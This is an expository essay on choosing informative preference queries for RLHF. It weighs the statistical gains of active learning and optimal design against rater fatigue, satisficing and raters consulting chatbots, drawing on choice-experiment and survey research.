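# Rater fatigue and satisficing as costs of informative preference queries

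## Preference queries and the case for choosing them carefully

A preference query asks a person to choose the best of two or more options, usually two. AI developers put these queries to paid raters and use the answers to train their systems to produce outputs people prefer. Collecting answers takes time and money, so researchers have devised methods for picking the queries from which a model should learn the most. These queries may also be the hardest to answer. Raters who face one close comparison after another can tire and start satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to let them move on. Such answers reduce the benefit of choosing queries carefully. The size of that reduction depends partly on statistics and partly on how raters behave, and much of the evidence about raters comes from survey research that predates language models.

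### From choices to a reward model

A large language model first learns to predict text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful speech. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can recognise the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

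In the standard version, the language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, which may still be incorrect. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with higher numbers for the kind of response that raters chose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. During this stage the reward model replaces the raters, scoring many responses that no person reads. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the choices themselves, but they need the same kind of data.

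Fitting numbers to choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response a value, and let d be the value of A minus the value of B. The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The probability is 0.50 when d = 0, 0.73 when d = 1, and 0.88 when d = 2. It depends only on the difference between the two responses' values, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. One unit of value is therefore the gap at which raters pick the better response 73 times in 100.

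Training searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Each answer pushes the estimated difference toward the rater's choice with a force of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave a choice a probability of 0.88, that answer pushes with a force of 0.12, while the opposite answer pushes with a force of 0.88. A careless click can therefore do more damage on an easy comparison than on a close one, at least for that training step.

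In the formula, a small d is the only reason a rater might waver. The formula has no term for which response the rater read first or how many queries came before this one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise and interface design among the factors that change real judgments.

### Who answers, and at what price

Early projects relied on few raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found that the first efforts used roughly 50,000 to 200,000 preference pairs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to rank four to nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Later projects reached millions of pairs. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

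The share of preference data that still comes from people is hard to establish. By 2024 and 2025, the documents for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 described training data that were mostly synthetic, or model-generated, though these data include more than preference labels. Chalkidis also found that the audit's newest documents, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not explain how the developers use human labels, if they use them at all. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

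Training can be done without human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RLHF dataset of 1.25 million prompts built without human annotators, although people ranked outputs for the evaluation. Much of the appeal of AI labels is their lower price. According to Lambert, a single human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million with human raters and under $14,000 with an AI judge.

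Companies still pay people for preference labels, and Lambert reports that frontier laboratories treat this data as a competitive advantage. Lambert explains this with the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are the reverse. Noise averages out over many labels, but a bias shared by all of them does not. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), for example, found that AI judges of long, referenced answers had substantially different preferences from people and in some cases seemed to respond to superficial features such as length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that human curation was the most effective component of a mixed human and AI pipeline. It raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points when the annotators could use search engines and other AI models.

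Some pipelines now send most comparisons to an AI judge and the difficult ones to people. Human raters in these pipelines therefore see a harder mix of queries than raters did in 2022, even before anyone applies a method for choosing informative queries.

Needing expert raters makes the scarcity worse. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys willing to teach and grade models. At that rate, a six-minute comparison costs $40. Developers also can't simply stockpile labels, because comparisons work best when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, prices a small contract at about $500,000, and expects the buyer to throw away a good part of the early batches.

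### Asking fewer questions

Active learning is the obvious response to expensive labels. An algorithm uses what the model has learned so far to choose the next comparison for a person to judge, rather than drawing it at random. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* claim savings of up to 80% of the annotation cost.

Algorithms can choose different preference queries depending on what they aim to learn. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties, queries whose two responses differ little in value, are the most ambiguous and so the most worth asking about. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) instead targets the uncertain differences in reward that matter most for improving the language model.

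Developers have often discarded near-ties instead, evidently judging these labels not worth training on even after paying for them. According to the documents that Chalkidis surveyed, OpenAI dropped the ties that its InstructGPT raters recorded, Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference, and Meta removed pairs of similar responses before fitting a reward model for Llama 3.

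The published gains from active learning vary widely, as do the raters who supplied the preferences. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used human choices between summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Its algorithm trained several small preference models, looked for pairs on which they disagreed, and favoured prompts unlike those it had already selected. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news data. An earlier attempt on the same kind of data found no benefit, which Melo and colleagues attributed partly to selecting redundant pairs.

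Those labels came from real people, who made mistakes. (Raters in this kind of work typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.) However, these people answered before the algorithm made its selection, so the data include their errors on hard pairs but not the effect of sitting through a session of hard pairs.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports far larger numbers. For every prompt, the system wrote sixteen responses, used a hundred slightly different reward estimates to predict the outcome of each possible comparison, and asked about the pair whose predicted outcome varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that had used 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices to match what the conventional method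 would achieve with a billion.

The tenfold figure needs care for two reasons. First, part of the gain comes from updating the models continuously as choices arrive, not from selecting pairs. Second, no human answered the queries. A large reward model, itself trained on human feedback, assigned each response a value, and a random draw from the Bradley-Terry formula produced the choice. This simulated rater is as reliable on the last query as on the first, so the experiment measures the value of informative queries when people follow the formula exactly.

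The gain from choosing queries carefully may sometimes be close to zero even before any rater gets tired. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to train models of up to seven billion parameters and found almost no improvement over random pairs, at about twenty times the running time per update. The study's selector looked for pairs with a large difference in estimated reward, so the result does not show whether choosing near-ties would help.

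### An older field with the same problem

Economists and market researchers faced this design problem decades earlier. In a choice experiment, which market researchers usually call conjoint analysis, a respondent chooses repeatedly between options described by a few attributes. The researcher varies the attributes to find out how much each one matters. The standard analysis uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model, with the value of an option calculated from its attributes.

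Suppose a respondent must choose between a bus that takes 20 minutes and costs $4 and one that takes 35 minutes and costs $2. Taking the fast bus means paying $2 to save 15 minutes, so the choice shows whether the respondent values a minute at more or less than about 13 cents. If the fast bus were also the cheaper one, nearly everybody would choose it and the researcher would learn almost nothing. But the first choice also takes more effort, because the respondent has to weigh time against money instead of seeing the better option at a glance.

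Respondents in choice experiments, like raters, are expensive and have limited patience, so researchers want precise estimates from a short questionnaire. The mathematical theory of optimal design addresses this problem, and active learning for RLHF borrows from it directly. Zhao and Jun trace one popular criterion, which reduces the joint uncertainty about all the parameters, to work from 1960. Choice experiments also provide records of what people do when an efficient design gives them one hard trade-off after another, which simulated raters cannot supply.

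### Three premises

The worry about informative queries is really an argument with three premises:

1. Informative queries are harder to answer than ordinary ones.
2. Harder queries draw worse answers than the statistical model assumes.
3. The resulting loss is large enough to cancel a substantial part of the gain from choosing queries.

The conclusion needs all three, and each can fail while the other two hold.

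Informative queries might not be especially hard. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Most raters would surely find the informative pair easier, because its responses give different answers. The opposite is true in another example, where the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences about a 1933 order on gold, and the most informative was two explanations of several paragraphs each, which gave raters much more to read. Whether informative queries are harder depends on the measure of informativeness and on the material.

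The premise about worse answers requires them to be worse than the statistical model assumes. Bradley-Terry predicts an even split at d = 0, so raters who disagree on near-ties may be behaving as predicted, and a good selection method has allowed for that. But if the true difference is 1 and distracted raters pick the better response 60% of the time instead of the predicted 73%, a reward model fitted to their answers will underestimate the difference as about 0.41.

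Departures from the ideal rater can matter in practice. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. We cannot tell from this figure whether difficult queries made those annotators inconsistent or whether they would have been inconsistent on any query.

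If a method needs 33% fewer labels than random selection, each label it chooses carries as much information as one and a half random ones, and the advantage disappears once poor answers destroy a third of that information. With a saving of 68%, poor answers would have to destroy about two thirds, and with a tenfold gain, nine tenths. These thresholds refer to loss beyond what random queries suffer, since raters get bored with those too, and beyond any errors already included in the measured saving. A modest drop in answer quality could therefore cancel a modest gain but leave most of a very large one.

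## What makes a query informative, and when that means a near-tie

Researchers who design preference queries mainly use three measures of how informative a query is: Fisher information, uncertainty about the answer, and mutual information. All three tend to be higher for queries whose answers are hard to predict. For a pair of identical options, however, uncertainty about the answer is at its maximum, while Fisher information and mutual information are both zero.

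Each measure builds on the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose raters judge responses by a few features, and let x list the differences between A and B on those features. The preferences the model has to learn are the weights, w, that a rater gives the features. With two features, the difference in value is d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Reward models for language are more complicated, but their last step is usually a weighted sum too. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the features that enter that last step.

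### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the weights. For a single query it is

I = p(1 − p) xx′,

where p is the probability that the rater picks A, and xx′ is a square table of products. With two features, the table has x₁² and x₂² on its diagonal and x₁x₂ in the other two cells. Information from separate answers adds up, and the inverse of the total gives the approximate variance of the estimated weights. In the simplest case, with one feature, a difference of 1 and p close to 0.5, each answer contributes 0.25. A hundred answers contribute 25, so the estimated weight has a standard error of √(1/25), or 0.2.

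The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It equals 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 when p is 0.7, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided query to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The factor xx′ depends on how much the options differ, and doubling every difference quadruples it. A near-tie always has a high p(1 − p), but its xx′ can be large or small.

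### Two kinds of near-tie

Take a rater who cares equally about the completeness and the clarity of a response, so that w = (1, 1), and consider three queries:

- x = (0.1, −0.1). Response A is slightly more complete and slightly less clear. The differences cancel, so d = 0 and p = 0.5. This is a similarity tie: the options barely differ.
- x = (2, −2). Response A is much more complete and much less clear. Again d = 0 and p = 0.5. This is a trade-off tie: the options differ a lot, but their advantages cancel out.
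- x = (2, 0). Response A is much more complete and equally clear, so d = 2 and p = 0.88. This is a clear choice.

The trace of the Fisher table, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives a rough score for each query. The similarity tie scores 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005, the trade-off tie 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 2, and the clear choice 0.105 × 4 = 0.42. By this score, one trade-off tie is as informative as almost five clear choices or 400 similarity ties, even though this rater is equally likely to pick either option in both kinds of tie.

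An even split on the trade-off tie is informative because other raters would not split evenly. Someone with weights of (1.5, 0.5) would pick A 88% of the time, and after about seven answers the gap between 88% and 50% would be twice its standard error. On the similarity tie, the same person would pick A 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,600 answers to reach the same standard. If the options are identical, x is zero and no number of answers helps, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes.

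The distinction between the two kinds of near-tie also matters when developers discard close comparisons. Meta's removal of pairs of similar responses should lose almost no information by this measure. Anthropic's rule of dropping the weakest preferences is riskier, because a rater who struggles with a large trade-off may also report a weak preference.

### From one query to a questionnaire

The trace ignores an important limit, which is that one answer cannot reveal two weights. The query (2, −2) shows how completeness compares with clarity, but it shows nothing about the sum of the weights, which determines how consistently the rater follows them. Designers therefore judge a whole set of queries together, usually by its D-error. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, define it as

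D-error = det(Ω)^(1/K),

where Ω is the inverse of the summed Fisher information, det is the determinant and K is the number of weights. A low D-error means that the estimates are precise overall, and designers call such a set D-efficient. Because Ω shrinks in proportion to the number of respondents, a design with half the D-error needs half as many people for the same precision.

Suppose a questionnaire has room for two queries. Asking the two clear choices (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives a D-error of 2.38. Replacing (0, 2) with the trade-off tie (2, −2) lowers the D-error to 1.54, so the survey needs 35% fewer respondents for the same precision. Replacing it with the similarity tie (0.1, −0.1) instead raises the D-error to about 31, which requires twenty times as many respondents as the trade-off tie.

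Asking the trade-off tie twice is worse still, because the determinant of the information matrix is then zero and no number of respondents is enough to estimate both weights. The same is true of any set made up entirely of exact ties. Each such query has w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0, so multiplying both weights by ten would leave all the predicted answers at 50%. An efficient design therefore needs some queries on which one option is better.

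Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, uses one attribute, such as price, to push the choice probabilities to the desired level. Her designs otherwise resemble standard ones. Scarpa and Rose cite her finding that the best level for two options is around 0.7 to 0.3, and conclude that exact balance is unlikely to be the most efficient. With the same feature differences, a 70/30 query has 84% of the information of a 50/50 query, and an 80/20 query has 64%, so a designer worried about hard questions can make them somewhat easier without losing much information.

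An algorithm that picks queries one at a time can use the same criterion. Stanford's course slides give the gain from adding a query as

log(1 + p(1 − p) x′Σx),

where Σ describes the model's current uncertainty about the weights and x′Σx is the resulting variance of its estimate of d. If Σ starts as the identity matrix and p stays fixed at its value for w = (1, 1), the first trade-off tie yields a gain of 1.10. Repeating it yields 0.51, then 0.34, then 0.25. Asking it a fifth time would yield 0.20, slightly less than the 0.21 from the clear choice (2, 0), so the algorithm switches.

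D-efficiency differs from looking for close calls in seeking this kind of diversity. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) aims to estimate all the reward parameters rather than settle individual predictions, and therefore prefers D-efficiency. Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated reward that has two peaks on a plane. When pairs were chosen for having the least predictable answers, the two points in each pair had similar rewards. D-efficient selection spread its pairs more widely and often compared several points with one reference point.

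### Utility balance in choice experiments

Market researchers came to favor near-ties through similar reasoning. Designers of choice experiments traditionally assumed that all the weights were zero. Under that assumption, every pair is a tie, p(1 − p) is always 0.25, and the only way to gain information is to make the options differ as much as possible. Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* that designers could do better by using reasonable guesses about the weights to build choice sets whose options have similar predicted value, a property called utility balance. The improved designs needed 10 to 50% fewer respondents for the same precision.

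Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, describe one of these designs. Huber and Zwerina started with an orthogonal design, in which the attributes vary independently of one another, and none of its 15 pairs was balanced. After they swapped and relabelled attribute levels, 11 of the 15 were balanced and efficiency was 33% higher. These gains are all calculated on the assumption that respondents follow the logistic formula as closely on balanced pairs as on lopsided ones.

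The gains also depend on the initial guesses. Huber and Zwerina found smaller but still substantial gains when the guesses were badly wrong, though the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the two-query example, the design with the trade-off tie needs 35% fewer respondents than the two clear choices if the true weights are (1, 1), as the designer assumed, and 19% fewer if they are (1.2, 0.8). If they are (1.5, 0.5), the supposed tie is an 88/12 choice, and the design needs 37% more respondents. One precaution is to average the D-error over a range of plausible weights, which Scarpa and Rose call a Bayesian D-error.

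The statistical advantage of near-ties depends on asking respondents to choose between options. Some surveys instead ask them to rate how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Such a rating shows the size of the difference, so its information depends on xx′ alone, and balancing the options brings no benefit. Hauser and Toubia studied a popular survey program that nevertheless chose balanced pairs for rating. In their simulations, its questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal set. In a survey about laptop bags, they estimated that response error was 16% larger on the program's questions than on the orthogonal set. Different people answered the two sets, and they were rating options rather than choosing between them, but the result doesn't support the idea that close comparisons make respondents more accurate.

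Hauser and Toubia also proved that for choices between two options, the best amount of balance rises with the accuracy of the answers. When raters are inconsistent, their answers are hard to predict even if one option is much better, so there is less reason to seek out close pairs. A designer who assumes that raters are careful will therefore choose pairs that are too close if the raters are actually careless.

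### Uncertainty about the answer

A simpler rule is to ask whatever question has the least predictable answer. Entropy is the usual measure of unpredictability. For a prediction p̂ it equals

H = −p̂ log₂ p̂ − (1 − p̂) log₂(1 − p̂),

which is 1 bit at 50/50, 0.53 bits at 88/12 and zero when the answer is certain. The formula contains p̂ and nothing about the features. A similarity tie and a trade-off tie both score a full bit, and an algorithm that follows this rule has no reason to prefer one to the other.

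Volume removal has the same weakness, although it looks more sophisticated. The method, popular in robotics, keeps a large set of candidate weights, each with a probability. When the rater picks A, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each candidate by the chance that a rater with those weights would have picked A. Candidates that predicted the answer keep most of their probability and the others lose most of theirs. The total amount lost is the volume removed, and the algorithm asks the query with the largest expected loss. If p̄ₖ is the average predicted chance of option k across all the candidates, that loss is

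1 − (p̄₁² + p̄₂² + … + p̄_K²),

where K is now the number of options. For two options it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the average prediction is an even split.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with identical options achieves the maximum. The chances of picking each of the K options must add up to one, so the sum of their squares can't fall below 1/K, and the expected loss can't exceed 1 − 1/K. Identical options reach that bound because their chances are equal under every candidate. With two identical options, every candidate loses half of its probability whatever the rater picks. This removes half of the volume, but the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same, so the model learns nothing.

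Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization, because search programs usually stopped at a good query near their starting point and missed the useless one that scored highest.

Even when the options differ, volume removal can select questions that nobody can answer. In the paper's main example, a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. Every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is treated as equally likely, so a question that splits the range in half looks ideal, and volume removal can select a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds if people never made mistakes, but in practice they can't tell the two movements apart.

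A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would split the range at 5, as the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does, and volume removal scores the two questions equally. Suppose a speed loses one unit of value for every metre per second between it and the rater's favourite. A rater whose favourite is 3 picks the better option 55% of the time when given 4.9 and 5.1, and 98% of the time when given 2 and 8. Averaged over all possible favourites, an answer carries about 0.007 bits of information for the first pair and about 0.76 bits for the second, roughly a hundred times as much.

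### When the model is unsure and the rater is not

Those bits are units of mutual information, which Bıyık and colleagues recommend in place of volume removal. For a given query,

mutual information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H(answer) is the model's uncertainty about what the rater will pick. E[H(answer | w)] is the uncertainty that would remain if the rater's weights w were known, averaged over the model's distribution of possible weights, so it measures how unsure the rater would be. The query's information gain is the first quantity minus the second, which equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the rater's preferences.

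A model can predict 50% for two reasons. It may predict that every possible rater would hesitate between A and B, in which case the answer provides no information. Or it may predict that half of the possible raters would firmly choose A and the other half would firmly choose B. The rater then has a clear preference that the model can't predict, so the answer provides up to one bit of information.

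For the three queries about completeness and clarity, suppose the model has narrowed the weights to two equally likely candidates, (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The Fisher column below uses their average, (1, 1), the same weights as in the earlier calculation. The other two columns use both candidates.

| Query | Fisher information (trace) | Expected volume removed | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
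| Similarity tie (0.1, −0.1) | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off tie (2, −2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Clear choice (2, 0) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Fisher information and mutual information rank the queries in the same order, with the trade-off tie first. That query is a tie only for a rater with the average weights. A rater who matches either candidate would choose the preferred response 88% of the time. The most informative query at this stage is therefore fairly easy, at least as the formula measures ease, which casts doubt on the premise that informative queries are hard.

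Informative queries tend to become near-ties as the model learns, unless more extreme trade-offs are available. Suppose further answers narrow the candidates to (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The trade-off tie is still the most informative of the three queries, with 0.028 bits against 0.003 for the clear choice, but a rater now picks the preferred response only 60% of the time. Earlier answers have already provided the information that easier questions could give. A more extreme trade-off, x = (10, −10), would raise the rater's accuracy to 88% and the information to 0.47 bits, but such a query may not exist. A survey designer can invent a very slow and very cheap bus, while an algorithm choosing among sixteen responses to a prompt is limited to those sixteen.

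### The evidence from robots

Bıyık and colleagues compared mutual information with volume removal in simulations and then with people. The simulations used four robot tasks, 100 sets of preferences and half a million candidate queries. Choosing queries by mutual information taught the model faster in all four tasks. The simulated raters also chose the lower-value option less often. The improvement was largest in the early queries, as one would expect if questions that are both easy and informative run out.

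The simulations also included randomly chosen queries, which led to slightly more wrong answers than those chosen by mutual information. This is direct evidence against the premise, because the informative queries were, if anything, easier than the random ones. But the simulated raters made mistakes exactly as the choice formula prescribes, so the simulations show that an informative query need not be a near-tie, but not how much effort a person would need to answer it.

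In the user study, 15 people judged movements of a simulated car and of a simulated robot that throws an object into baskets, and 12 judged movements of a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" on a seven-point scale. Participants found the questions chosen by mutual information easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among those questions, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks.

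At the end of each simulated task, participants compared two movements, one based on what the model had learned with each method. They significantly preferred the one based on mutual information. The model had therefore learned more from the easier questions about what people wanted, which matters more than the ratings of ease.

The study is small, and its choice of baseline favours the new method. Volume removal is known to produce near-identical options, so it isn't hard to find a method whose questions are easier to answer. None of the participants answered randomly chosen questions, so the study can't show whether questions chosen by mutual information are as easy as random ones. Mixing the two methods within a session was a sensible way to keep the comparison fair, but it meant that nobody spent a whole session on one kind of query.

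### What the formula counts as easy

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their approach, which is only as accurate as the model of the rater it uses to identify easy questions. In the usual model, ease depends only on the value difference d. A rater with weights of (1.5, 0.5) has a value difference of 2 on the query (2, −2), and a rater with weights of (1, 1) has the same difference on (2, 0). The formula predicts that both will pick the better response 88% of the time. But the first rater has to decide whether extra completeness makes up for lower clarity, while the second only has to notice which response is more complete.

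Some theories of effort also leave out the length of the options. Hauser and Toubia cite a 1980 theory by Shugan in which the cost of thinking is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in value between the options. Halving the difference quadruples the effort, which fits the idea that near-ties are tiring. But under this theory, choosing between two long essays takes the same effort as choosing between two words if the difference in value is the same.

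A second problem is that raters can miss a large difference altogether. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be much worse than its rival, yet look just as good to a rater in a hurry. Xing multiplies the true difference in value by an attention factor β and adds a term η for habits such as favouring the longer response:

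log-odds of picking A = η + βd.

When η = 0, setting β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Setting β = 0 makes the rater pick at random, so the answer has the highest possible entropy but carries no information about the difference in value.

Fisher information about the true difference d becomes β²p(1 − p), where β is the rater's attention and p is the probability of picking the better response, so halving attention on a near-tie leaves a quarter of the information. Suppose d is 2 but β is 0.1. The rater picks the better response 55% of the time, and a model fitted on the assumption of full attention (β = 1) estimates the difference as 0.2, making a clear choice look like a near-tie. Each answer gives about 0.0025 units of information about d, compared with 0.105 from an attentive rater, so it takes about 42 of these answers to match one attentive answer.

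We can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right. Xing shows that a small d with full attention and a large d with little attention produce the same answers, and more answers of the same kind don't help. If β is the same for every query, the problem is harmless, because all the estimated values shrink in proportion and their order doesn't change. But if β varies from query to query, the model can rank responses wrongly even when most raters pick the better response in every pair.

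The evidence that attention varies in this way is indirect. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and looked for margins that no single set of scores can reproduce. For example, A might narrowly beat B and B easily beat C, yet A only narrowly beat C. Such patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, against 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer probably takes more attention. Uneven attention would explain the excess, but Xing points out that pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern.

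Hidden differences are a particular risk for algorithms that select pairs with unpredictable answers. When raters overlook a flaw, their votes split evenly, the model's prediction stays near 50%, and the algorithm keeps selecting similar pairs as uncertain. Selecting by mutual information does not prevent this if the algorithm computes it with the wrong β. The algorithm will then treat a pair with large feature differences as a valuable trade-off tie and keep sending it to raters who cannot see what separates the two responses.

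## Satisficing, random answers and honest indifference

Raters sometimes miss a difference between two responses because they have stopped looking for one. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) sets out his 1991 theory of when people start satisficing, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon.

A careful answer takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgment, and matches the judgment to one of the available answers. Krosnick calls it optimizing when the respondent does all four thoroughly. In weak satisficing, the respondent still goes through every step but with less care, perhaps taking the first option that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment, and instead picks an answer that the question's wording suggests would be easy to defend, or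 picks arbitrarily if the wording suggests none.

Respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, and motivation depends partly on whether the respondent thinks the survey matters. Krosnick also says that fatigue lowers motivation. An algorithm that selects informative queries most directly affects difficulty, while hiring and pay largely determine ability and motivation. The theory has no formula for combining the three conditions, so a developer can't use it to predict how much extra satisficing a harder set of queries will cause.

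Krosnick's evidence comes largely from existing questionnaire studies, and most of it fits his theory. Respondents who take the first acceptable option should favor options near the top of a printed list, and whenever order made a difference in studies of printed lists, it favored the early options. These effects were stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. A 1927 study also found that the effects grew as questions became harder and respondents became tired. But a 1988 study found them no stronger among people who cared less about the topic or were less certain of their views, which fits poorly with the large role the theory gives motivation.

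### Shortcuts when there are two options

Most of the information a rater needs to answer a preference query is on the screen rather than in memory, so satisficing raters save effort mainly by reading and checking less. A weak satisficer might skim the second response, or check one claim in each response and ignore the others. A strong satisficer might choose by length or polish, always pick the left-hand response, or guess.

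Raters who must choose between responses can't give everything the same score, as they could on a rating scale. Krosnick reports that people take this shortcut more towards the end of a questionnaire. Rankings generally produce better data than ratings, but the difference disappears once researchers remove the respondents who took the shortcut. However, a rater who would have scored both responses 7 out of 10 still has to choose between them somehow, and may do so no more thoughtfully.

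A newer shortcut is to have a chatbot answer the question. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. The share of participants with at least one apparently AI-assisted answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from participants' behavior because they couldn't see what participants did in other windows. They suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers fell.

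Other estimates vary as widely. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer an open-ended question. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had seen answers they attributed to AI.

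Software that completes a whole survey by itself seems to have been rarer, at least in the spring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 that a detection tool had flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't test it. The flagged responses were so poor that the lead author suspected old-fashioned scripted bots. When the team gave the survey to modern chatbots, the chatbots outperformed the human participants on nearly every measure.

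None of these studies measured how often paid raters consult a chatbot before choosing between two responses. A rater who only wants to finish can guess faster than they can paste two long responses into a chatbot. Raters are probably more tempted to use one when they must explain their choices in writing, or when their employer penalizes them for disagreeing with colleagues. If they do, the developer pays human prices for AI labels, with shared biases that don't average out.

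### Four causes of an even split

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 50 choose each. There are at least four explanations:

- **A true tie.** Every rater has weighed the responses and finds them equally good.
- **Lapses.** One response is better, but the raters answered at random without looking.
- **A missing opinion.** The raters looked but have no basis for a preference, as when people with no legal training compare two explanations of a tax rule.
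- **Disagreement.** Half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B.

The Bradley-Terry model, fitted to the pooled answers, assigns the two responses equal value in every case. That is correct for the true tie but wrong for the lapses, and it may be wrong for the tax explanations, since an expert might see at once that one of them contains an error. For the raters who disagree, it describes an average preference that may not match any individual rater's.

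Asking the same people again would help separate these cases. If a rater picks A with probability p each time and doesn't remember the earlier answer, the chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% at a true tie and 79% for a rater who values one response 2 units more than the other.

| Cause of the even split | Same answer when asked again | Answers to easy queries | What would improve the data |
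|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | 50% | Accurate | Nothing, the estimate is right |
| Lapses | 50% | Often wrong | More attentive raters |
| Missing opinion | About 50% | Accurate on familiar topics | Raters who know the subject |
| Disagreement (±2 units) | 79% | Accurate | Separate estimates for each group |

Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Respondents have even offered opinions about things that researchers made up.

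People who give unstable answers may still have opinions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer political questions using whatever ideas come to mind first. A rater may think that a response is admirably thorough but far too long, and choose differently depending on which thought comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if such a rater picks response A 75% of the time, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a difference of 1.1 units between the two responses' scores.

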